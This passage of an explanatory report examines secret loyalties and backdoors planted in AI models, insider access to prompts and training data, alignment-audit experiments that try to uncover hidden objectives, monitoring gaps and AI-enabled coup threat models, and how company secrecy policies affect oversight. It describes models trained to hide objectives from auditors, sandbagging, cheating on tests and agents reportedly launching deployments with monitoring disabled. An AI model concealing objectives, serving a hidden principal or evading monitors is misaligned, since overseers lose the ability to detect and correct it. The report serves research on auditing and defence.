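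A narrow loyalty is close to what security researchers call a *backdoor*, where the attacker decides during training both when the model will misbehave and what it will do. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a broad loyalty as one where the attacker supplies only a goal, such as advancing a certain person's interests, and the model works out when and how to act. The model must therefore be able to identify the person and what they want, recognise an opportunity, weigh the chance of discovery and choose an action that suits the situation, none of which a backdoor requires. In hybrid cases, a password switches on a loyalty, and the model then uses its own judgment about how to serve it.

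Banerjee and Aarne instead think the main difference between a backdoor and a secret loyalty is how capable the model is, and that the tampering may be technically identical. If they are right, an intervention that gives today's model a crude bias could give a more capable future model a strategy. The two views are partly compatible, since a model has to be capable to turn a goal into a plan, but they differ on how hard the attacker's job is. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that a general loyalty would take considerably more training data than a backdoor, which would give colleagues more to notice, but says this is uncertain and needs experiments.

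In laboratory experiments, researchers have trained narrow loyalties into models that anyone can download, and audits that examined only the models' answers failed to detect them. It is not yet known whether present methods can produce broad loyalties.

### Who has access, and what a change leaves behind

The engineers running a product normally edit its system prompt, perhaps with a policy or safety team signing off. If the company keeps the file under version control, colleagues can see the old and new text, the time of each edit and the account that made it. xAI could date the May edit to within minutes, so it evidently had such a log and presumably knew which account made the edit. But somebody has to check the log for it to be useful, and a prompt published on GitHub is informative only if the live product receives the same text.

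In *post-training*, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a vast body of text and shapes its behavior with chosen examples, ratings of its answers and reward signals. Ines's formula belongs to this stage. Most of this material is private, so tampering with it normally takes insider access, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Junior researchers and engineers handle the data and the model directly, and they attract less attention than executives. Senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less rigorously than text from the public internet, because they are more alert to outside attackers than to their own staff.

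The record of post-training is much larger than the record of a prompt and harder to read. Developers routinely save copies of the model during training, along with a measure of its error at each point, so crude damage to the model shows up as a sudden jump in the error. If they have also stored a digital fingerprint of each copy, they can tell when someone has replaced the approved model with another. They can also keep a history of who changed a dataset or reward formula and when. Even with these records, a reviewer may be unable to tell what the model learned from a given change. The reviewer also cannot simply repeat the training and compare the results, because two runs of the same recipe do not normally produce identical models.

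*Pre-training* comes before all this. The model learns from trillions of fragments of text, much of it from the public web. A data team at the company collects and filters the text, but anyone who publishes online may contribute to it, deliberately or without knowing it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator used public material to plant a weakness in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, so a hidden instruction can enter a model without any employee being involved. But outsiders cannot know whether their text will get through the filters or have the effect they want, and Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether this indirect route could produce a sophisticated loyalty.

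A careful developer can record the address and date of each data source and log every filter applied to it, which would help investigators trace a problem they already suspected. A complete record probably isn't feasible yet, because saving the full state of the model and its data at every training step would require enormous storage. Records therefore tend to be better for later, more visible stages. Colleagues can read a suspicious prompt in a minute, but they could spend months examining a suspicious dataset and still not be sure whether it contained anything hidden.

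These descriptions assume that people do the work, but AI agents are doing more and more of it. A change that once needed several engineers may come to need only one person with enough authority over the agents. However, that person's instructions to the agents would leave a new kind of record. The instructions would probably have to be in fairly plain language, so a colleague with access to them could understand them more easily than the resulting model.

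### Could a leader use such a model to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the head of an AI project could make its models loyal to one person without colleagues knowing. Nobody can take over a country alone, they write, because soldiers have to follow the orders and officials have to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. If AI systems come to do the work of both, whoever controls the systems will no longer need anyone's consent. Systems that were openly loyal to one person would cause alarm, at least in a democracy, so a leader who wanted to seize power would have a reason to hide the loyalty. Their examples include a military robot that passes its security tests and takes part in a coup after the armed forces have deployed it.

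Today, a company leader who wanted to corrupt a model would have to get past many researchers, some of whom would object or talk. As AI takes over the research, fewer of them remain. A loyal model that helps to build its successors could also pass the loyalty on. Davidson focuses on this risk in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, where his example of a hidden goal is to advance one person's interests and spread the same loyalty to other powerful AIs. A loyalty that began in a research department could thus reach systems that an army buys years later. He thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

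Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and limited emissions only during them. These companies show that insiders will deceive regulators and customers for money, and that many employees can work alongside a fraud without stopping it. But they are poor evidence that a company's leader would attempt a coup, which could lead to prison if it failed and would require far more than a false test result to succeed.

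For a secret loyalty to cause harm on this scale, training must also produce the loyalty the principal wanted, and the model must keep it hidden and be both capable enough and in a position to act on it.

Producing the loyalty may be easier than it sounds, because current models can probably already infer what would serve a prominent person or government. The risk for the plotter is that the training also changes other behaviour. When researchers trained models only on insecure computer code, the models gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, including that AIs should enslave humans. Colleagues would soon notice a loyalty that spread like that. Experiments with narrow loyalties have not had this problem, but those loyalties fall far short of the flexible, patient loyalty that a coup would need.

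Whether the instruction or loyalty would stay hidden is harder to judge. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a company can monitor it, as it cannot monitor a human conspirator's private thoughts. The company can also deny its agents any unmonitored channel. In practice, the monitoring has gaps. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' activity was escalated for review. They also report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with the monitoring disabled. A conspirator who runs the company may also be able to influence the monitors, and ordinary tests of monitoring do not cover that case.

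Banerjee and Aarne, who take the threat seriously, judged in 2026 that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf, though they expected that this might change in the near future. Their judgment already looks weaker. Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly, and they describe agents that tried to hack government websites and other companies in 2026. Such agents have agency in the ordinary sense. But breaking out of a restriction is a much shorter task than serving a hidden principal for years, and these incidents are not evidence that anyone has made a model do that.

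According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little of importance beyond setting the direction.

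These numbers are limited evidence because the companies choose what to measure and report it themselves, and the link between the amount of code and research progress is uncertain. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. Anthropic also reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research it measured. People at the leading companies still set the broad direction and decide whether to train or release a model. Davidson's threshold is expert-level research, and a loyal model could pass its loyalty on unnoticed only if colleagues also stopped checking its work. Neither condition is fully met, but companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. Even if they are too optimistic by several years, that leaves little time to adapt safeguards,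 most of which were not designed for this danger.

Besides doing research, a loyal model could gain influence by persuading the people who rely on it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have chosen it anyway, and a choice in a trial is easier to influence than a general's decision to obey an order. Still, the agents needed only a hidden directive, not a grand strategy, to influence people who were willing to take advice.

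The coup argument is probably weakest in what it assumes about events outside the company. Armies and ministries would have to hand over much of their work to AI systems that share the same loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy models from several developers and have its staff use them to check each other's work. An executive who corrupts his own company's model is unlikely to have corrupted his rivals' models, so this should help as long as the rivals' models are roughly as capable. It would help much less if one company's models became far more capable than the rest, which is also when its leader would have the most to gain.

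Lesser abuses could happen without any of this. A founder who wanted a chatbot to protect his reputation, or a hiring tool to pass over his critics, would need only a model with a narrow loyalty, which researchers have already built.

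## Can colleagues find an objective they were not told about?

Ines could find the hotel bonus by reading the scoring formula. If she had only the finished model, she would have to work out the objective from the model itself. That is the task of an *alignment audit*, an investigation of whether a model has objectives its developers did not state. In March 2025 Anthropic published the best-known test of such audits, in which one group of researchers hid an objective in a model and three of four other teams found it. Later tests cover many more models and mostly have lower success rates. Success depends heavily on what the auditors can see and how the objective got into the model.

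### The 2025 auditing game

The experiment comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers trained a version of Claude to please its *reward model*, a program that scores a model's answers during training, much like the one that scores Ines's hotel rankings. The altered Claude aimed for a high score even when people would have preferred a different answer. The researchers taught it 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as that they gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, however unsuitable, and to computer code with unconventional variable names. They then trained the model not to reveal its objective when asked.

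The four teams did not know the objective. Three of them had a sample of the model's training data and its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. All three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks described such audits as taking a few days.

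Reading the training data helped because Marks and colleagues had taught the biases through invented documents describing them. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could search the data for an explanation.

Asking the model about its goals was much less useful, since it had learned to conceal them. But the researchers had trained it to keep the secret only when writing the assistant's side of the conversation. When they made it write the user's next message instead, it occasionally disclosed the objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the original rate as 1.2% of samples, or 11.4% when the model had to complete a sentence about the assistant in the third person. An auditor can draw hundreds of samples, so even a rare disclosure may be enough if the auditor recognises it.

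Researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates it into recurring patterns called features. Some features became active when the model pursued its hidden objective, even if the request was harmless.

The replication suggests that such internal evidence may be harder to remove than the disclosures. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, and found that after concealment training neither way of switching roles worked. But one feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding pointless decimals, recommending films or urging people to vote. They had no team audit the model blind, so they could not say whether someone unaware of the objective would have understood what the feature meant.

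The original result supports the view that auditors need weights and training data, but it is not the proof it is often taken to be. Only one team lacked them, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of access, because each successful team had both.

Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data by meaning and examining the model's internals were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents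 may succeed less often on other models.

A newer tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a trial of it on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same chocolate habit. According to the abstract of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agents with the tool did better than those without it and could succeed without seeing the training data. Access to a model's internals can therefore sometimes make up for missing training data, at least in a game whose answer the toolmakers know.

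### Tests on more models

Auditing one model with one objective gives little evidence of how well audits work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them for *AuditBench*. Some flatter the user, and others cheat on programming problems by writing the expected answers into their code. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

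Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from sample conversations and two from documents that describe it. In each pair, one model went through a stronger form of training against disclosure. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, audited each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a second AI wrote diverse text openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of replying in a conversation.

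These averages combine very different results. On models that had learned from documents, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because it led them to repeat what they had read about themselves. On models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger concealment training, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Ines's model is closer to this harder kind, because it learned from scores on its rankings to favour the chain, and nobody wrote documents telling it about that preference.

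AuditBench also complicates the lesson about weights, because *white-box* tools, which inspect or alter a model's internals, did worse than the best *black-box* tools, which use only its outputs. On the easiest group of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger concealment training they left the agent slightly worse off than chat alone. One tool, intended to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. With it, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

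Still, the successful black-box tools need more access than customers of an ordinary chat product get. The auditor must be able to make the model continue raw text, write the user's side of the conversation or begin its answer with words the auditor has chosen. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and the agent rarely discovered this through chat. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs.

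Good evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One tool correctly showed that a model's internal activity concerned the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that makes a model describe the behaviours it has learned, and reports better results on AuditBench than any other black-box or white-box method it compared. An auditor needs the model's weights to attach the add-on, so the leading method on this benchmark is again one that an outsider cannot use. *WaXup* (2026) tries to make this kind of self-report more reliable by merging models with different behaviours and training on descriptions of both. Both methods learn from models with planted behaviours, so they may do less well on an objective that someone introduced in a way the researchers never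 simulated.

Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier than a real accusation, because an employee who accuses a colleague of tampering with a model cannot offer ten theories. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set a standard closer to what a company would need. Its auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was. They also had to give evidence that a referee found clear. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in that study.

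A person can still add a good deal to an automated audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, correctly sorted all five within two hours. On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of their goal, but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

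This was an easy case, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide and Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is unsure whether today's assessments alone would reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year from now.

### Planted objectives and real ones

In all these tests, researchers chose the objective and then measured whether an auditor could find it. Nobody can measure success this way on a real model, because if auditors find nothing, either there was nothing to find or they missed it. The tests are therefore the best evidence available, but a real case may be easier or harder.

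They may be easier because training a finished model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small and readable part of its internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an objective that developed over long training might be more diffuse. The 2025 objective also produced dozens of strange habits, and an auditor needed to notice only a few. Favouring one hotel chain would produce a single habit that looks fairly ordinary. Most importantly, the auditors had been given a reason to look and time to do it. Ines has no reason to suspect her own model, and investigating it is not her job.

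On the other hand, the researchers worked hard to conceal the objective. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told VentureBeat that building the 2025 model was a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project" that required the team to invent new techniques. An employee acting alone might hide a directive much more crudely. The directive someone added to Grok's prompt in May 2025 was so conspicuous that users noticed it at once. A real plot may also leave evidence that no game includes, such as an odd change-log entry, a contract with the beneficiary or a colleague who remembers an unusual request.

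Marks told VentureBeat in 2025 that Anthropic could probably catch hidden objectives in every case that arose at the time, though he warned that this might not last. AuditBench makes his confidence look optimistic. A small model working alone is a weak substitute for a team of specialists, so auditors can probably do better than 58%, but they could do much better than the 22% average on the hardest models and still fail often.

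### Is a loyalty easier to find than an accident?

Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty should be easier to find than an objective that arises by accident, mainly because a loyalty has a beneficiary. Few people could plant a loyalty that threatens a country. Banerjee counts about 25 principals who deserve the most attention, including senior officials in rival and allied states and the heads of AI companies. The list grows to between 500 and 2,000 if it includes every technical insider with access to training. An auditor can test for loyalty to each name in turn, whereas an accidental objective could be almost anything.

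AuditBench partly supports this, since its agents often had the right evidence but didn't think of the right explanation. A list of names supplies possible explanations in advance. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning the model from outside revealed nothing unless the auditor knew the beneficiary or was told everything, and that knowing only the name helped little. Inspecting the training data worked better.

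An auditor with a list of names also has to guess which situation activates the loyalty. Testing 25 names in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations, compared with about 2,100 in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues. A large company could perhaps run that many. With 2,000 names the total rises to four million, and the auditor may still have left out the situation that activates the loyalty.

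The list is also designed with coups in mind. It would include Elon Musk, as the head of an AI company, so testers using it would have had a reason to check whether Grok 4 favoured his opinions. It would not include a hotel chain that might benefit from a commercial favour. Such favours have thousands of possible beneficiaries, though a company could draw up its own list from its customers, investors and partners.

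Banerjee also suggests that a method for planting a loyalty might come with a way of detecting it. Defenders could plant the same loyalty in a copy of the model, study the traces it left and look for them elsewhere. Whoever plants a loyalty will also want to check that it worked, so some test for it must exist. Banerjee rightly calls this a weak claim. AuditBench's tools often worked on models trained in one way and failed on models trained in another, so the traces of one method may not reveal the next. The person who planted the loyalty can check it easily because they know whom it serves and when it should appear, but their colleagues don't know either of these things. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* still lists whether interpretability methods can detect such loyalties as an open question.

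Banerjee suggests that when AI agents do the tampering, defenders should monitor the instructions people write to the agents instead of trying to understand everything the agents do. This is promising if the company keeps those messages out of the suspect's control. It would not catch a sales director who asks a programmer in person to add one term to a formula.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments cross-check models from different companies, which could also expose a loyalty that only one of the models has. Ines could run the same hotel searches on a rival's model and see whether the chain drops down the list. If it did, she would have reason to be suspicious but no proof, since two models with no hidden loyalty will also disagree if they were trained on different bookings. The comparison would miss an accidental fault that affects every company's models, as some may.

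Finally, Banerjee points out that catching a loyalty can expose the person behind it. The company can then dismiss that person, and the state can prosecute them. An accidental objective has no culprit, and it may return in the next model. Having a culprit to expose helps only after the loyalty has been found. Investigators also need to be careful, because the person who benefits from a loyalty may not be responsible for it. If xAI's account of the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt is right, an employee protected Musk without being asked, and an investigator who assumed the beneficiary was responsible would have wrongly blamed Musk.

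### What an auditor has to be able to see

Knowing what a disloyal model would do helps auditors only if they can give it a convincing opportunity to act. That takes material from inside the company. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and code that real deployments use. This made its conversations much harder to tell from real ones, raising their realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, but realism should matter more for a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

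The other methods also depend on access. Searching the training data requires permission to open it, and attaching an introspection adapter or studying a model's features requires the weights. The change history is at least as important and much easier to consult, though these experiments did not test it. An employee without the training data, the weights or the change history is in much the same position as the fourth team in 2025, except that the team knew to look for a hidden objective.

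That describes Ines fairly well. She can run a few hundred searches and notice that the chain does better than its reviews seem to justify. To find out why, she needs either the formula or a colleague who is allowed to read it and willing to tell her what it contains.

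## Why do AI companies restrict what their own staff know?

If Ines asked to see the scoring formula, her employer could give a respectable reason for refusing. Engineers change jobs, and if few of them have read the formula, one is less likely to take it to a rival travel site. AI companies have the same reason on a much larger scale, since one good training technique can save a fortune in computing and may take only a few sentences to explain. This is a strong argument for hiding how a company makes a model but a much weaker one for hiding what the model is supposed to do, and the same restrictions can easily hide both.

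### Techniques that fit in a conversation

A finished model's weights are a very large file. A company can keep the file on a few servers, log everyone who opens it and watch for large transfers. A technique is harder to protect because it may be spread across code, design documents, chat messages and slides, and employees who have worked with it can still remember it after they resign.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine how developers could protect such techniques. They see no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to guard. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Experts at their workshop said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

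A stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights only let the thief run one model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing for the same result. But some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody else finds them, so there may soon be no reason to keep a particular one secret.

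Insiders sometimes steal AI secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for China's benefit. Taking documents leaves evidence, but someone who memorised a technique and explained it to a new employer would be much harder to convict, so the lack of such convictions is weak evidence that this is rare.

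### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels, each meant to protect against a stronger attacker than the last. They illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a way to train models with much less computing, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

| Level | Attacker | What Dr Chen gets |
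|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | The whole recipe, which any employee can open |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | A summary, after her manager asks the other team's leader |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | A summary without the techniques, sent through a logged channel |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and state resources | A similar summary, after two people approve it, with a hidden mark that would identify her copy |
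| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, $1 billion and state resources | A summary on removable media, from a team whose members she can't identify |

A company cannot lock all its techniques in one place, so it relies mainly on compartmentalisation to limit how much any one person or break-in can expose. At level 2, the limits depend on managers' discretion. Level 3 adds codewords, separate confidentiality agreements and software that enforces the boundaries. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a spy working in one cannot read the others' files. At level 5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once.

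The first two levels require little, and many companies may already meet them. Staff begin to notice the constraints at level 3. Level 4 brings strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of what employees publish and a duty to report certain relationships. Level 5 forbids remote work on the protected techniques and may require people to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that level 5's ban on working across compartments is particularly awkward for AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from several areas.

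The levels are based on the judgment of 20 experts, a literature review and the researchers' experience, not on a comparison of how much companies at each level leak. The experts agreed that compartmentalisation was essential and that people were a bigger danger than exotic hacking. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered these essential against hostile states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted them. Few disputed that the highest levels were costly or that strong attackers made strong measures necessary, but the experts differed over whether a given company's techniques were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

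The study is about confidentiality and covers tampering only where it could expose secrets. A company could therefore reach level 5 even if one of its compartments contained a hidden directive. Dr Chen would learn from her summary which data suited the recipe, but not whether the recipe also trained the model to favour someone.

Some of the measures would help against both dangers. Level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, and Level 4 includes compulsory holidays, partly because colleagues may notice something odd when the usual operator is away. Limiting who can change a prompt or reward formula makes tampering harder, but limiting who can read it makes tampering harder to notice. The February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt needed no approval, but users could easily spot it because they could read the prompt.

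### OpenAI's tents and its shared code

OpenAI has strictly limited staff access to at least some projects. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), relaying a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, describes a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used this system for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", though the company later began giving people access to the particular parts they needed. Tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

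OpenAI reportedly sped up its security changes after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. It suspected DeepSeek of *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tents don't prevent distillation, because it requires only the answers that customers can see. They make more sense as protection against an employee who might leave for a competitor or pass secrets to a foreign government.

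A Reuters report that NDTV republished in November 2026 gives a very different impression of OpenAI's security. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it stored most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither all its code nor the models' weights.

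Both accounts can be right if the tents cover a few important projects and the shared repository covers most of the rest. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources both said the company had restricted access to sensitive work. It is unclear how much work the company counts as sensitive, and whether the separate repositories include the reward formulas and training data in which someone could hide an objective.

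The shared repository was a weakness. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository. The amount of code may have deterred thieves in the past, but AI agents can now search it for them. Agents could also search it for an employee who suspected a hidden directive, provided the directive was in the shared code and the employee was still allowed to read that code.

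Staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security, and in August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on it. A company that had put speed first for years may have left its code open to staff because that was convenient, rather than to make itself accountable. It could then restrict access without considering what other benefits the openness had.

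In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept private conversations. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that employees had found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. Prosecutors say that the engineer had hidden it there about two days earlier and that security staff later found a similar device in his bag. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that, according to the complaint, he was not authorised to enter the room. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

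The purpose of the alleged recordings is also unclear. In October the prosecutors suggested he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, as The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports. A month later they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign state. At a hearing on 24 November, however, they said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" at that point, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. His lawyer said most, if not all, of the government's concerns would prove unfounded. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans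 to ask for a delay.

The case shows why a company might worry about conversations as well as files, since a recorder in that room could capture research plans without its owner opening a repository. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The case is not yet evidence that spies or thieves have infiltrated the company.

### Conjecture's written policy

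Most companies do not publish their rules for internal secrets, but Conjecture, a small company working on AI safety, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. Conjecture used the word for anything that might help others build more powerful AI sooner, such as code that trained models faster. Even the company's interest in a published technique could count, because revealing it might draw attention to the technique.

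Every project had to be classified as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Information about a private project could be shared with named groups, which could include other organisations, and anyone could know about a public one. Staff could say that they were working on something secret, but ideally nobody without a need to know would learn how many secret projects existed or who worked on them.

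Conjecture justified this with a calculation. If each of 30 employees independently has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. With five people it is 77%. The assumption of independence is crude, since colleagues influence each other, and 95% is only an example. But a secret is still more likely to be kept when fewer people know it, and limiting who knows would be equally useful to someone hiding misconduct.

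To add a person to a secret project, a member consulted the project leader, then gave the other members a chance to object. Conjecture's "infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy, settled any objection and could veto a newcomer even if everybody else agreed. He had access to all secret and private projects. Anybody could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Releasing information was harder, because all members and the coordinator had to agree before a secret project became private. Making a private project public required the members' unanimous consent and a strong majority among trusted outsiders, whom the company was still recruiting.

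Under the policy, anyone who deliberately leaked information, including senior leaders, would be dismissed immediately. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate. If he was the suspect, the next person in line would decide. Conjecture openly acknowledged the strain on employees, many of whom had most of their social life at work. It considered giving secret teams a trusted confidant who would know only the outline of the project, but did not promise to do so.

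Conjecture told staff to share secret information by word of mouth where possible, much as Dragonfly's leaders reportedly avoided taking notes. But Conjecture also required a written list of who knew each secret, so an investigator could at least find out whom to question. The policy covered only AI capabilities and expressly excluded matters that were merely bad for the company's reputation, so managers could not have cited it to hide an embarrassing customer without first changing it.

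Under the policy, whether someone with the duty and power to object would know about a hidden objective depends on who is hiding it. If a researcher had used a secret project to give a model an undisclosed objective, Leahy would have had access to the project and could have stopped it. If Leahy had wanted the objective himself, the policy did not require anyone above him to know. A coordinator who did not also run the company would have been a better check.

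### Whether the reasons extend to the objective

Security is a good reason to hide methods, because a competitor who learns how the travel site trains its model can train a better model of its own. Knowing that the model favours one hotel chain would not help a competitor build anything, though the competitor could tell a journalist.

Methods and objectives can be hard to separate. Ines's formula is a method, with exact weightings that may have taken years to tune, but it also contains the objective, in the form of the bonus. The company could tell a reviewer what the formula rewards and roughly how much, and protect most of the method by withholding the exact figures. Someone independent would still have to check that description against the real formula. Dr Chen's summary is adequate for choosing data but would be useless as an audit, because the team that wrote it also decided what to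 leave out.

A research goal can itself be a valuable secret. Before OpenAI released o1, rivals would have learned something just from hearing that it was training a model to reason at length. This can justify keeping an objective from most employees for a time, but not from safety reviewers, who add very little risk of a leak. If each person is 95% likely to keep the secret, as Conjecture assumes, the chance that everyone keeps it falls from 60% to 54% when two reviewers join a team of ten.

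A similar division makes sense for dangerous findings. If testers discover that a model can give useful help with growing a pathogen, or that it has found a flaw in widely used software, few colleagues need the laboratory protocol or the exploit code, and spreading either could do serious harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some techniques for making a finished model more capable are cheap enough for small groups to apply to public models, which is a reason to guard those techniques too. But the people who decide whether to release the model need to know that the danger exists, which they can learn without seeing the protocol or code. If the company deliberately trained the model for such work, it still needs reviewers, and the danger is a reason to vet them carefully.

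Market-sensitive plans are different because the secret may be the purpose of the work, such as a new product, a merger or a large customer. A company preparing to sell shares, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, has both legal and commercial reasons to limit who hears such news early. As with any unreleased product, the company can keep the purpose from engineers for a time, but not from reviewers. Commercial sensitivity also doesn't justify withholding everything about a deal. The travel site could reasonably keep from Ines what the chain paid, but not the bonus, because it changes the rankings she is responsible for.

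Some tests require a company to hide an objective. The teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game had to find a model's hidden objective, so telling them what it was would have defeated the test. A fake phishing email measures caution only among staff who don't expect it. Level 4 of the RAND framework includes *canary traps*, false information that a company plants to identify the source of a leak. Such secrecy is easy to defend if the organisers know the full objective, keep the altered model away from customers and tell everyone afterwards. However, anyone caught tampering with a dataset can claim it was an exercise. To prevent that, the company can register every test in advance with someone outside the team, whom employees can ask if they find something suspicious.

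## What does internal secrecy cost in safety and accountability?

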